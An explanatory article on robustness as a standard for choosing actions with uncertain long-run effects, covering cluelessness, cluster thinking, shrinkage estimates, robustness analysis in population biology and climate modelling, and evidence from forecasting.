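# Robustness as a criterion for choosing actions whose long-run effects may be good or bad

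## Actions that may do good or harm in the long run

Robustness is a standard for choosing between actions whose results are hard to predict. A verdict on an action, such as "this would do more good than doing nothing", is robust if it holds across a stated range of models, probabilities or values, not just under one best guess. Operations researchers were discussing the idea for planning problems by the early 1970s. Philosophers and philanthropists have since applied it to the harder case of actions whose effects over centuries may be good or bad on balance.

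The usual standard is to choose the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, an action with a 30% chance of producing 10 units of good and a 70% chance of doing 2 units of harm has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6. A cruder measure is the action's sign, meaning whether its total effect is positive or negative compared with a stated alternative.

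An action's total effects are hard to judge because they include the distant consequences of small changes. In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes someone who helps an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them reach places at slightly different times, and they delay or advance other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, and everything that person does counts among the effects of helping the old lady. Those effects will almost certainly matter more than her safe crossing.

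An action's distant effects do not fade away, because the number of people whose identities it alters grows from one generation to the next. Good and bad effects also do not reliably cancel out. Suppose, to simplify, that each distant effect adds or subtracts one unit of value, independently and with equal probability. The total's typical distance from zero then grows in proportion to the square root of the number of effects. For 10,000 effects, the average distance is about 80 units.

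But for every way that helping the old lady could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible way that walking past her could. If we give the two equal probability, these distant effects cancel out and don't change the difference in expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

Greaves's argument relies on some principle of indifference, a rule for giving possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. The unrestricted version leads to contradictions. Someone who knows only that a book will come from a shelf of single-coloured books can divide the possibilities into red and not red, and give red a probability of one half. If they list n colours instead, red gets 1/n. Greaves replies that a restricted version must be right, since ordinary reasoning about coins and medical tests relies on one, and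 that it clearly applies to the mirror-image stories. She concedes that nobody yet knows how to state the restriction in general.

### Reasons on both sides

In cases of complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect the distant effects of one action to be substantially better than those of another, specific reasons to expect the reverse, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. When she wrote, the standard estimate of its value counted only the deaths of children under five that the nets prevented, and this benefit alone placed the charity above most others.

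Saving a child also changes the size of the population, directly for perhaps sixty years, then through the child's own children, and also because birth rates respond to lower child mortality. People disagree, with serious arguments on both sides, about whether a larger population is good, and its effects could outweigh the direct benefit of saving the child. The arguments for overpopulation and for underpopulation are not symmetric, because they rest on different facts, so the disagreement between them is no reason to set the odds at fifty-fifty.

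In one case from climate policy, it is unclear whether an action would advance even its own goal. Spraying sulphate particles into the stratosphere would reflect sunlight and cool the planet, and it is cheap enough that a small country might do it alone. *What consequences?*, an essay that opened a 2017–18 series on cluelessness, explains why it is unclear whether public work on the technique would do more good than harm. Publicity could lead to international agreements that govern its use. It could also alert governments that had never considered the technique, and some of them might then build the capability. Secrecy is not obviously better, because leaked knowledge may do more harm than open knowledge. The essay is less convincing on bednets in Uganda. It lists possible harms, such as a larger supply of recruits for rebel groups, but claims only that each has a non-negligible, unknown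 probability. That leaves open whether these possibilities matter more than the harmless kind in the story of the old lady.

Someone choosing between two job offers faces the same problem on a smaller scale, with good reasons on each side and no formula for combining them. Greaves points out that most people in this position decide somewhat arbitrarily and do not feel paralysed. She concludes that either donors' sense of cluelessness is excessive or conflicting reasons do not fully explain it. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, an essay that shares its title with her paper, sees an important difference of degree between the two cases, because people understand the mechanisms that determine whether a job will suit them far better than those that determine how the whole future goes.

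A person is clueless, in the sense used here, when they have no justified verdict on which of two actions has the better total consequences. This is a much stronger condition than being unsure. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* distinguishes the two on the grounds that a question can be very hard while careful investigation still supports a reasonable expectation about the answer. By contrast, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the division into simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

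### When the evidence allows several probabilities

Computing an expected value requires one probability for each outcome, and in cases like these the evidence may not supply it. Operations researchers call uncertainty deep when the evidence does not support a single probability distribution, or a single model, of the outcomes. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe a scale of uncertainty that Walker and colleagues proposed. At the mild end, ordinary statistics describe the situation adequately. Further along, analysts can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Beyond that, they do not know how the parts of the system are related, and at the far end they do not know what they are ignorant of. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level just past the mild end, where the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no single one.

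A representor is the set of probability functions that represents a person's beliefs when no single function is justified. A probability function assigns a probability to everything relevant to the choice. Some philosophers picture the representor as a committee whose members each have definite opinions.

If the action that yields either 10 units of good or 2 units of harm has probability p of the good outcome, its expected value is 10p − 2(1 − p), or 12p − 2. If the evidence is consistent with any p between 0.1 and 0.4, the expected value ranges from −0.8 to 2.8 and changes sign at p = 1/6, so the evidence doesn't settle whether it is positive or negative. Greaves suggests that, on this approach, an agent is clueless when different probability functions in their representor assign the highest expected value to different actions.

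One response is to pick a single probability for each outcome anyway. Orthodox Bayesians hold that a rational person always has a single probability function, and Greaves allows that they may be right. For climate policy, the philosopher John Broome similarly recommends making a best guess at the probabilities and maximising expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad trace the interest in robustness to the worry that a policy can be the best one on that guess but catastrophic in expectation on other probabilities that the evidence does not exclude. A Bayesian can reply that a sensible best guess already gives the catastrophic possibilities their due weight. The dispute therefore depends on where the guess comes from, and DiGiovanni objects that it is arbitrary because nothing in the evidence favours that number over many others.

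Someone who accepts this complaint and keeps the whole set can no longer simply choose the action with the highest expected value, because that action may differ from one function in the set to another. Refusing to act does not help, since doing nothing is one of the options being compared.

### What "robust" can mean

The proposed remedy is robustness, which means preferring an action that looks good on many of the candidate assessments to one that looks best on a single assessment. *What consequences?* argues in part for activities "robust to moral & empirical uncertainty". The proposal has no definite content until someone specifies the assessments. A model, as the term is used here, is any complete way of assessing the options. Models can differ in the state of the world they assume, the causes they include, the probabilities they assign, or the moral values they use to score outcomes.

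Robustness across states of the world is more demanding than robustness across the probabilities in a representor. If an action beats doing nothing in every possible state, and the choice does not affect which state obtains, then the action has the higher expected value on every probability function, because an average of positive numbers is positive. But an action can have the higher expected value on every probability function in a representor and still be worse than doing nothing in some states. For example, an action that gains 10 in one state and loses 4 in another has a positive expected value whenever the first state has a probability above 2/7. If the representor gives that state probabilities from 0.4 to 0.8, the action's expected value lies between 1.6 and 7.2, although it still does harm in the second state.

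Robustness can also be assessed across a range of moral values. Two people may agree on every probability about bednets and still reach opposite conclusions because one counts additional lives as a benefit and the other does not. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, who developed methods for planning under deep uncertainty at the research organisation RAND, ask that an action perform well on different measures of value as well as in different futures. Mogensen and Thorstad set that requirement aside and consider only empirical uncertainty.

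Writers disagree about what "robustness" means. Lempert and his colleagues call a strategy robust if it does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across many plausible futures. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied the word to views in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). He defined a view's robustness as, roughly, the odds that it would stay the same if the person who holds it gained more information, more perspectives or more intelligence. He warned against confusing this with precision. A calculation carried to three decimal places can still change greatly when someone notices a missing factor.

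DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, a November 2025 note for the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats robustness as a property of the argument for an intervention. An intervention is robust to the extent that the case for choosing it over inaction is not sensitive to factors that are unusually hard to estimate, above all undiscovered ways it might backfire. Under the test in his 2026 essay, a comparison fails if it changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details of a coarse picture of the future. He argues there that every comparison of total consequences fails because of unawareness, which means not having conceived of some relevant possibilities or having conceived of them only in crude groups.

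Good performance across models, stability under learning and independence from arbitrary choices do not always occur together. Five estimates of the value of bednets that all leave out population size may agree closely, yet all five may change once someone includes it, so the verdict performs well across the models but is unstable. A verdict can also be stable although some models contradict it, if further study would discard those models. Someone also has to estimate how likely a verdict is to be stable. A donor who puts 90% on her verdict surviving further study may have no better reason for 90% than for 50%, in which case her confidence depends on an arbitrary choice.

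### Three projects and five models

Suppose a foundation can fund one of three projects (A, B or C) or do nothing (N). The evidence leaves it with five probability functions, P1 to P5, and no justified way to choose among them. The table gives illustrative expected values for each option under each function, in arbitrary units, with N fixed at zero.

| Option | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
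| A | 100 | 40 | 10 | −20 | −60 |
| B | 12 | 10 | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry is already an average over many possible outcomes. The −60 for A means that the harms outweigh the benefits when weighted by P5, but A is not certain to do harm even if P5 is the right function.

A has the highest expected value under P1, P2 and P3, B under P4, and C under P5. When the values are averaged across the columns, the best action depends on the weights. With equal weights, A is best, at 14 against 6.4 for B and 1.4 for C. With 10% on P1, 20% each on P2, P3 and P4, and 30% on P5, A's average drops to −2 and B is best, at 4.9. Choosing the weights amounts to adopting a single probability function, which the foundation could not justify doing.

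Which option is robust depends on the rule for getting from five columns to one choice. C has a positive value in every column but never achieves much. B yields at least five times as much as C in four columns and does a little harm in the fifth. A is the best option in a majority of the columns, which someone who counts wins could call robust, but it is also the only project that might do great harm in expectation. The answer also depends on how far the entries can be trusted, which the table doesn't show. If the 1 for C under P5 is a guess that could as easily have been −1, then C isn't reliably positive either.

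## Cluster thinking: limiting the weight of any single argument

Karnofsky's 2014 GiveWell post defining robustness is mainly about how to choose when some assessments deserve more trust than others. He contrasts two styles of reasoning. A sequence thinker builds one model of the decision, breaks it into questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts the conclusion that follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, judges which option is best from each, and weighs these judgements against each other. A perspective can be a detailed calculation or a rough pattern, such as "plans like this have usually gone badly".

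In a sequence thinker's calculation, one large number can outweigh everything else even if it is a guess. A cluster thinker limits the weight of any uncertain perspective, however large the benefit it implies. Karnofsky calls this sandboxing. For example, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

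### Rotavirus vaccines and space colonisation

Karnofsky's main example compares Charity A, which vaccinates children against rotavirus, with Charity B, which does basic research to improve the odds that people eventually colonise space. The sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar. She halves A's figure because the evidence may be overstated, and again because the organisation may not be competent.

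For B, she decides how many saved lives space colonisation would be worth and multiplies that number by B's effect on the probability of colonisation. She then cuts the result by 95% because the calculation is speculative, by 75% for doubts about competence, by 80% because experts seem to prefer A, and by 95% because charities like A have a better track record. The four cuts leave 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1/8,000 of the original figure.

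Even after such large cuts, B still ranks above A if its original figure is more than 2,000 times A's, as it is in Karnofsky's example. Ratios of that size are easy to reach when the benefit includes everyone who might ever live in space.

The cluster thinker considers the same facts. The calculation for A is unlikely to be badly wrong, so it counts strongly in A's favour. B's higher adjusted figure counts only slightly in B's favour. A also has the better organisation, the support of experts and the better track record, and she is fairly confident of all three. She chooses A without settling how likely or how valuable space colonisation is.

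The sequence thinker and the cluster thinker both calculate expected values, but they use expert opinion differently. The sequence thinker uses it to discount the estimate, and a large enough number elsewhere in the calculation can offset the discount. The cluster thinker treats it as a separate judgment that larger numbers in the calculation do not change.

Cluster thinkers often add what Karnofsky calls regression to normality, which means that the stranger the action an argument recommends, the more robust the argument has to be. They can do this by including "what seems normal is good" among the perspectives they weigh.

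Karnofsky gives no rule for setting the limits. A crude cap on the entries in the earlier table shows that the choice of limit can change which of the three projects is best. Suppose the foundation weights the five columns equally but counts no entry as more than 10 or less than −10. A's average falls from 14 to 2, because its two largest gains and its two losses all shrink to 10 units. B's average falls only from 6.4 to 6, so B is now best. B stays best with any cap between about 2.3 and 62, while A is best with a higher cap and C with a lower one.

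### Reasons for limiting an argument's weight

One bad input can make a long calculation badly wrong. Karnofsky illustrates this with an argument for cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten propositions that together support signing up, and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. The product of ten such numbers is between 0.1% and 11%. If the right probability for just one of them were 1 in 100,000, the product would be at least 50,000 times too high.

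Karnofsky argues that these mistakes mostly make plans look too promising, because people overlook conditions that must hold for a plan to work and overestimate the probability of the ones they list. Correcting the mistakes therefore tends to lead back to familiar options. This is a good reason to distrust claims of enormous benefit. It is less helpful when people have overlooked a further consequence, such as the effect of bednets on population size, because that consequence could make the action either better or worse.

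Karnofsky's next argument uses the example of a drunk person who has found a chain of reasoning in favour of jumping from a height. The drunk person could discount the conclusion because he is drunk, but he would have to choose the discount with the same impaired judgement. A fixed limit on the weight he gives to strange arguments would protect him better. Karnofsky thinks almost everyone is fallible enough for some of this to apply to them, though he accepts that the comparison is weaker for people with better reasons to trust their own reasoning.

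Of Karnofsky's arguments, the one about unknown unknowns bears most directly on cluelessness. He expects most of the good or harm from a donation to come from effects that nobody has listed. A calculation cannot include these effects, but he believes cruder signs can help predict them. In his experience, following ordinary morality often has good results that nobody expected, and expert opinion often shows which conclusion the arguments he hasn't yet thought of will support.

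If Karnofsky is right, people have some evidence about the sign of effects they cannot foresee. But he offers impressions rather than data, and nobody can form such impressions about consequences that arrive after their death. A clueless person does not know whether the pattern continues for centuries. Karnofsky also points to forecasters' success in combining several models, but that is evidence about predictions that someone later checked.

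Karnofsky prefers sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for making the final choice, and he says the world needs more sequence thinking than it has. A written chain of reasoning lets other people find the weak step, whereas a cluster thinker often can't say which patterns influenced her. Sequence thinking also produces unconventional ideas and a deeper understanding of a subject, and it corrects the habit of treating large and small problems alike. Karnofsky admits that he first resisted several ideas he now considers extremely important, including that aid to poor countries is more cost-effective, because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic.

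### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

The mathematical case for cluster thinking comes from an earlier post, GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). It argues against ranking charities by their estimated value alone, however rough the estimates are. Someone who did this might let a child drown to save a $1,000 suit, on a wild guess that medical research could save two lives with the money.

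The beer website BeerAdvocate applies the remedy to its ratings by adding ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average of 3.66 stars, to each beer's real ones. This keeps a beer's score close to the average when it has few reviews. A beer with three five-star reviews scores about 3.97, and a beer with a hundred such reviews scores about 4.88.

The same adjustment works for charities if both the starting belief and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The starting belief, or prior, has mean m and standard deviation s, where the standard deviation measures how widely values spread around the mean. The new estimate is x, and its error has standard deviation e. The adjusted estimate is

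(m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²).

This is an average of m and x, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). When m = 0 and s = 1, the formula simplifies to x/(1 + e²). An estimate of 10 with an error of 2 becomes 10/5 = 2. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 becomes 1,000/1,000,001, or about 0.001. The second estimate is a hundred times larger, but its error is so large that the result stays very close to the prior mean of 0.

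GiveWell used this result to answer a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless you hand over five dollars. If you give the threat even a 0.01% chance of being real, a large enough number of victims seems to make paying worthwhile. But if the estimated benefit of paying is X and the error in that estimate is also X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). This peaks at 0.5 when X = 1 and falls towards zero as X grows, so beyond the peak a larger threat gives you less reason to pay.

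The peak adjusted value rises with the number of independent estimates. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* considers several such estimates, each equal to X with an error of X. Combining K of them reduces the error to X divided by the square root of K, and the adjusted value becomes KX/(X² + K). For X = 10, the adjusted value is about 0.1 with one estimate and 5 with a hundred. GiveWell concluded that a donor with poor information gains more by checking a charity's story from many angles than by refining one calculation. It warned that formal estimates are rarely independent, because they tend to share data and simplifications.

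The peak also depends on how quickly the error grows. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate, and suggested the square root of X as one alternative. The adjusted value would then be X/(X + 1), which rises towards 1 without peaking. Karnofsky replied that the chance of the true value being zero or less stays constant only if the error grows in proportion to the estimate. Assuming a constant chance is reasonable for rough calculations, but it does not follow from the mathematics.

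Carl Shulman, another commenter, objected to using a normal distribution, or bell curve, as the prior. Under a normal prior, results more than seven standard deviations from the mean have a probability of about one in hundreds of billions. Yet vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Someone who held this prior could never believe that, whatever the evidence. Karnofsky agreed that nobody should take the normal prior literally, and defended a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. He expects most common distributions to give the same broad result.

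### Several models at once

*Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky 2014) extends the method to any number of models. Karnofsky compares two bets that each offer a 50% chance of $100. One depends on a fair coin and the other on whether a little-known business goes public, for which the 50% is a guess. Both have an expected value of $50, but a better model could change the second figure a great deal. Karnofsky therefore gives each model a spread of the values that an improved version might produce, then averages the models using the same inverse-variance weights.

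Suppose the investor's poor record suggests that bets he likes lose $10 on average, give or take $20. If the coin calculation has a spread of $1, combining it with his record gives about $49.85, and he should bet. If the business calculation has a spread of $100, the combined value is about −$7.70, and he should not.

### Size and sign

The business bet changed from good to bad because the investor had evidence that his bets tend to lose money. The prior for an action with long-run effects has to come from another source.

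When the prior mean is zero, shrinkage never changes the sign, because the formula multiplies the estimate by a positive number smaller than one. A small change to the prior mean removes this guarantee. With a mean of −0.01, the estimate of 10 with an error of 2 barely changes, to about 1.99, but the estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 becomes −0.01 + 0.001, or about −0.009. With a prior mean of 0.01, the second result would be about 0.011. The prior determines the sign in this case, and shifting its mean by one fiftieth of the prior's standard deviation is enough to reverse it.

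If each estimate's error equals the estimate and the prior mean is −0.01, a positive estimate stays positive if it is below 100 and turns negative if it is above 100. An action with an estimated benefit of 50 passes, and one with 1,000 fails. Rough predictions of disaster shrink in the same way. With a prior mean of 0.01, an estimate of −1,000 with an error of 1,000 becomes 0.009.

In GiveWell's follow-up post, zero stands for the good that an average charity does with $1,000, so a positive result means "better than average". Whether the project is better than doing nothing depends on whether the average charity does good overall. A log-normal prior assumes that it does, because it allows no negative values. Ord rejected that prior partly because some interventions do harm.

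GiveWell acknowledges that nobody knows which group of cases should supply the average. For a deworming charity, the group could be other deworming charities, all health charities, or all altruistic spending, and the figures don't exist for any of them. Karnofsky recalls that when BeerAdvocate weakened its prior, little-known beers displaced the mainstream ones at the top of its list. BeerAdvocate could calculate its average rating, but no one has a record of the total consequences of past actions over several centuries, so a prior mean of −0.01 is as arbitrary as one of 0.01. DiGiovanni's complaint about best guesses also applies to this choice of prior.

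Karnofsky's partial answer is that when an estimate is rough enough, the adjusted value lies close to the average for all comparable opportunities, even if nobody knows that average. A donor can therefore conclude that the project is probably not extraordinary compared with the others. This limits how far the project's value can plausibly differ from theirs, but if the average is unknown, the donor still doesn't know whether the project's expected effect is good or bad.

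### Objections to cluster thinking

Because the weights are vague, a cluster thinker can use them to protect a conclusion she already likes. In the comments on the 2014 GiveWell post, Helen Toner noted that the method closely resembles rationalisation, where a person who loses one argument produces another. Nick Beckstead worried about the same thing in himself, since with ten arguments for a view he could lose one and feel secure because nine remained. Karnofsky agreed that cluster thinking and rationalisation are hard to tell apart, and added that sequence thinkers can rationalise too, though their reasoning is easier to check.

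Beckstead also objected that arguments shouldn't be weighed by their certainty. Suppose an action would be odd, rude or against company policy, but an uncertain argument about a nuclear meltdown favours it. The meltdown should matter more. Karnofsky replied that uncertainty limits how much weight an argument can get, but that importance still affects its weight within that limit. A moderately certain argument can therefore matter a great deal, while an extremely uncertain one can matter only a little. This reply handles the case if the meltdown is moderately likely, but it leaves the size of the limit to judgement.

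Robert Wiblin objected that the ceiling makes people insensitive to scale. A donor might believe the solar system is all there is, give space colonisation full marks for potential, and still prefer another charity. If astronomers then discovered that the universe is 10²² times larger, the donor's decision would stay the same, because colonisation already had full marks. Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinkers make fewer mistakes, but make them where the stakes are highest, so their average results may be worse. Karnofsky answered that ignoring the discovery could be reasonable, and that examples like the drunk person show sequence thinkers making plainly irrational choices. Neither offered data on how the two styles perform when the stakes are extreme.

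Regression to normality biases decisions towards convention. Karnofsky concedes that it can make people conform to "highly problematic beliefs", and thinks that most people already defer to convention far too much. He would still support unusual ideas when acting on them exposes them to testing and does not crowd out better ones. He also denies that his method rules out work on unlikely catastrophes. He trusts the rule of thumb that one should take precautions against the worst risks one can think of, and this rule can count as one of the perspectives. The bias also matters for actions with long-run effects, because conventional actions have distant consequences too, and their familiarity is weak evidence that those consequences are good.

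A more basic objection is that one good model could make cluster thinking unnecessary. Ord argued that the 2011 post conflated two questions, whether to maximise expected value and how to calculate it. A correct calculation already includes the prior, so a donor who does one doesn't need a separate limit on uncertain arguments. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for GiveWell, replied that the calculation is usually too hard to do explicitly and that rules of thumb often come closer to the right answer. Karnofsky likewise regards both styles as approximations to an ideal that neither reaches. On this view, cluster thinking is a practical method for estimating expected value rather than an alternative standard.

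Models can also be combined in more than one way. Beckstead imagined one model with a value of 1,000 and a spread of 10, and another with a value of 10,000 and a spread of 100. Weighting them by inverse variance gives about 1,089. Assuming instead that exactly one model is right, with even odds, gives an expected value of 5,500. Under this second method an extreme model keeps its influence, so there is no sandboxing. Karnofsky defended the first method by arguing that his models are complementary ways of looking at a question, so a person needn't decide which one is true. Owen Cotton-Barratt doubted that either method was right. He argued that when two confident models disagree this much, one of them is probably badly wrong, and the truth is unlikely to lie between them.

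The foundation's five columns are closer to Beckstead's case. They contain rival probability functions, and nothing suggests that they are independent noisy measurements of one quantity. The foundation therefore cannot use inverse-variance weights to choose among A, B and C.

GiveWell now does much of its adjustment for uncertainty inside a single model. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* addresses the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated. GiveWell thinks it mostly avoids this by adjusting key inputs sceptically before it calculates. It plans to make these adjustments more consistently and to check more often how much its results depend on particular inputs.

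The distinction also comes up in arguments about AI policy, which are often about whether a limited success is worth having. Some people dismiss a law or technical advance on the grounds that it would matter only if something much harder also succeeded. Others, who call themselves cluster thinkers, support it because they can describe a future in which the harder thing fails and the smaller success still matters a great deal. Critics reply that a sequence thinker can add that future to her model and give it a probability. Defenders of the label say that people who rely on one model leave such futures out in practice, but the critics doubt that anyone has shown this. The two sides disagree about whether the model includes enough routes to a good outcome, not about whether to limit the weight of an uncertain argument.

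## When agreement between models is evidence

Cluster thinking assumes that several perspectives together are more trustworthy than any one of them alone. Part of the case for this is arithmetic. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, and three models predict 4, 9 and 20. Their squared errors are 36, 1 and 100, which average 45.67. The average prediction is 11, which has a squared error of 1.

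The general rule is an identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared difference between the predictions and their mean. Here it is (49 + 4 + 81)/3 = 44.67, and subtracting it from the average squared error of 45.67 leaves 1, the squared error of the mean prediction. The identity holds because each model's error is the difference between its prediction and the mean prediction, plus the difference between the mean prediction and the truth. Squaring that sum and averaging over the models leaves no cross term, since the differences from the mean add up to zero.

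The spread is never negative, so the squared error of the average prediction is never larger than the models' average squared error. The average prediction can still do worse than the best model, and in this example it only ties with the model that predicted 9. By the identity, averaging helps most when models make different mistakes, and it doesn't help when they all make the same prediction. If all three models had predicted 20, the spread would be zero and the average would be as wrong as each of them.

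A smaller error also doesn't guarantee the right sign. If the true value is −1 and three models predict −2, −1 and 12, their average prediction is 3. Its squared error is 16, while the mean of the three models' squared errors is 56.67. But the average prediction has the wrong sign, although two of the three models correctly predicted a negative value.

### Five models that all say "positive"

Agreement between models is evidence for an answer when the models would have been less likely to agree on it if it were false. Suppose five models each classify an action's total effect as positive or negative. Each is right with probability 0.6, whichever answer is true, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that all five classify the effect as positive is 0.6⁵, or about 0.078, if it is positive, and 0.4⁵, or about 0.010, if it is negative. If both answers were equally likely beforehand,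 unanimous agreement on "positive" raises the probability of a positive effect from 0.5 to 0.078/(0.078 + 0.010), or about 0.88.

If one shared assumption about population growth determines all five answers, the five models provide only as much evidence as one, and the probability that the effect is positive is only 0.6. If each model is right half the time, the probability stays at 0.5 even when they all agree. If each is right 40% of the time, their agreement is evidence that the effect is negative.

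Even a suspicion that the models share errors makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the five models are copies of one another in this sense, and an 80% chance that they are independent. Five positive answers then raise the probability of a positive effect to about 0.67, compared with 0.88 if the models were certain to be independent. Copies always agree, whereas independent models of this quality seldom do, so the agreement raises the chance that they are copies from 20% to about 74%.

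For numerical predictions with partly related errors, statisticians use an effective number of models:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of models and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The formula assumes that the errors are of similar size and centre on zero. Ten models with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent models. A hundred such models are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more never raises the figure above 2. Estimating r directly requires a record of the models' errors, and therefore of the true values.

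### Independent lies in biology

Scientists often have to rely on models they know are false. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, argued that a complete model of an ecosystem would need perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and more measurements than anyone could make. He proposed studying the same problem with several simpler models, each with different simplifications but a common biological assumption. If the models give similar results, those results probably don't depend on the simplifications. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", he wrote. The method is now called robustness analysis.

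Levins's example of a robust result is that uncertain environments lead species to evolve broad niches, meaning they can live in a wide range of conditions. He derived it from one model with two distinct habitats and from another with a continuous range of environments. Both ignored genetics, so he added a third model with a simple genetic system, which supported the result.

He also gave an example of agreement that should not persuade anyone. In a standard equation for population growth, a species that can multiply faster ends up with a smaller average population. A quite different model of many predators and prey gives the same result. The models agree because in both, a high growth rate also makes an oversized population crash faster, a feature that nobody intended and that may not hold in nature. Adding a term for outside predators to the first equation can reverse the result.

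The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised robustness analysis in 1993, and Weisberg sets out their argument in *Robustness Analysis* (2005). A scientist may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all of them are false, or know neither. A result that follows from every model is guaranteed to be true only if at least one model is true. Scientists turn to robustness analysis because all their models are idealised, and therefore false. Orzack and Sober argued that the shared result is then no evidence. They also objected that comparing models with each other involves no new observation of the world.

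Weisberg accepts that their argument is valid for arbitrary collections of models. His reply concerns models that share a causal structure, and his main example is the effect of a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. In the simplest model, the ratio of average predator numbers to average prey numbers is rb/m, where r is the rate at which prey multiply, m is the rate at which predators die, and b is how efficiently predators turn captured prey into offspring. If r = 1 and b = m = 0.5, the ratio is 1. A pesticide that lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7 reduces the ratio to about 0.57, so the prey gain relative to their predators.

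This result still holds when modellers limit the size of the prey population, and also when they limit how much each predator can eat. The first change removes other features of the simplest model, such as its endless regular cycles. Weisberg then looks for the structure that the models share and states that, other things being equal, a general pesticide will favour the prey if prey growth mostly controls the number of predators and predator deaths mostly control the number of prey.

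On his account, comparing the models identifies this conditional but does not confirm it. The confirmation comes from earlier evidence that such equations describe real populations well. Applying the conditional to a particular lake still requires showing that the structure is present there and that nothing else interferes. This answers the charge that robustness analysis replaces observation, but it makes the method depend on earlier observations.

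In a 2025 paper, Brian McLoone, Orzack and Sober argue that deriving a result from another model only reveals a logical truth, which a perfect reasoner would have known already. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that real scientists don't know in advance which assumptions a result depends on. When they derive it without some false assumption, they learn that the assumption was unnecessary, and they can be more confident that the core the models share produces the result. He concludes that agreement can add some support, though this support "may never be very strong".

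### From model land to the climate

Several experiments may agree because the hypothesis they support is true. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) gives the example of pollen grains jittering in water. One early suggestion was that a sexual drive in the pollen caused the movement. Inorganic particles moved in the same way, which ruled out a sexual drive and favoured Einstein's explanation that water molecules were striking the particles.

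Harris argues that models differ from experiments because their results occur in "model land". Several epidemic models may all show an intervention eradicating a disease. The fact that it would work in reality can explain their agreement only if the models are adequate for answering that question, just as someone's weight explains the reading on a bathroom scale only if the scale works. She concludes that a leading account of why agreement between experiments is evidence cannot be extended to models that make incompatible assumptions about the same system.

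Dethier's *The Unity of Robustness* takes the opposite view, that agreement between models confirms a result to the same degree, and for the same reasons, as agreement between experiments. Both positions are compatible with the arithmetic above. An experimenter whose five thermometers share a factory fault has the same problem as a modeller whose five models share an assumption.

This argument has practical consequences mainly in climate science. Pirtle and colleagues (2010) surveyed six leading journals and found 118 articles that relied on agreement between models to inspire confidence in their results. They asked what such agreement means and argued for assessing how independent the models are. Lloyd, who defends agreement as a strength of climate models, cites their survey.

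Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, examined three things that agreement between models about future climate might provide: a high probability that the hypothesis is true, a significant increase in scientists' confidence, or a more secure claim to have evidence for it. She found that the arguments she considered established none of these for the models of the time. Her conclusion concerns only what agreement adds. Climate scientists also have physical theory and a temperature record to support their predictions.

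Models that disagree about the direction of a change can still provide evidence about its size. Climate models often differ on whether a region will become wetter or drier, but in many such regions most of them predict a change that is small compared with ordinary variation from year to year.

### What forecasters' records show

Unlike these arguments, forecasting offers many cases in which people later learned the answer. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Over about two decades, they gave more than 80,000 probability estimates, often by dividing 100% among three outcomes, such as a rise, a fall or no change. Tetlock scored the estimates against what happened.

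He also used a questionnaire to separate "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones. The foxes forecast better, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own fields. This supports Karnofsky's advice to use several perspectives, but Tetlock compared people who already thought in these ways, so the foxes may have differed from the hedgehogs in other respects. Formal statistical models beat both groups, so a single good model can be better than a person with many perspectives.

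J. Scott Armstrong's *Combining Forecasts* (2001) reviewed 30 comparisons that tested averaging more directly, with every forecast given equal weight. The combined forecasts had 12.5% less error on average than the typical individual forecast, with reductions ranging from 3% to 24%. These gains are useful but far smaller than in the example with predictions of 4, 9 and 20, as one would expect if real forecasters share many of their errors.

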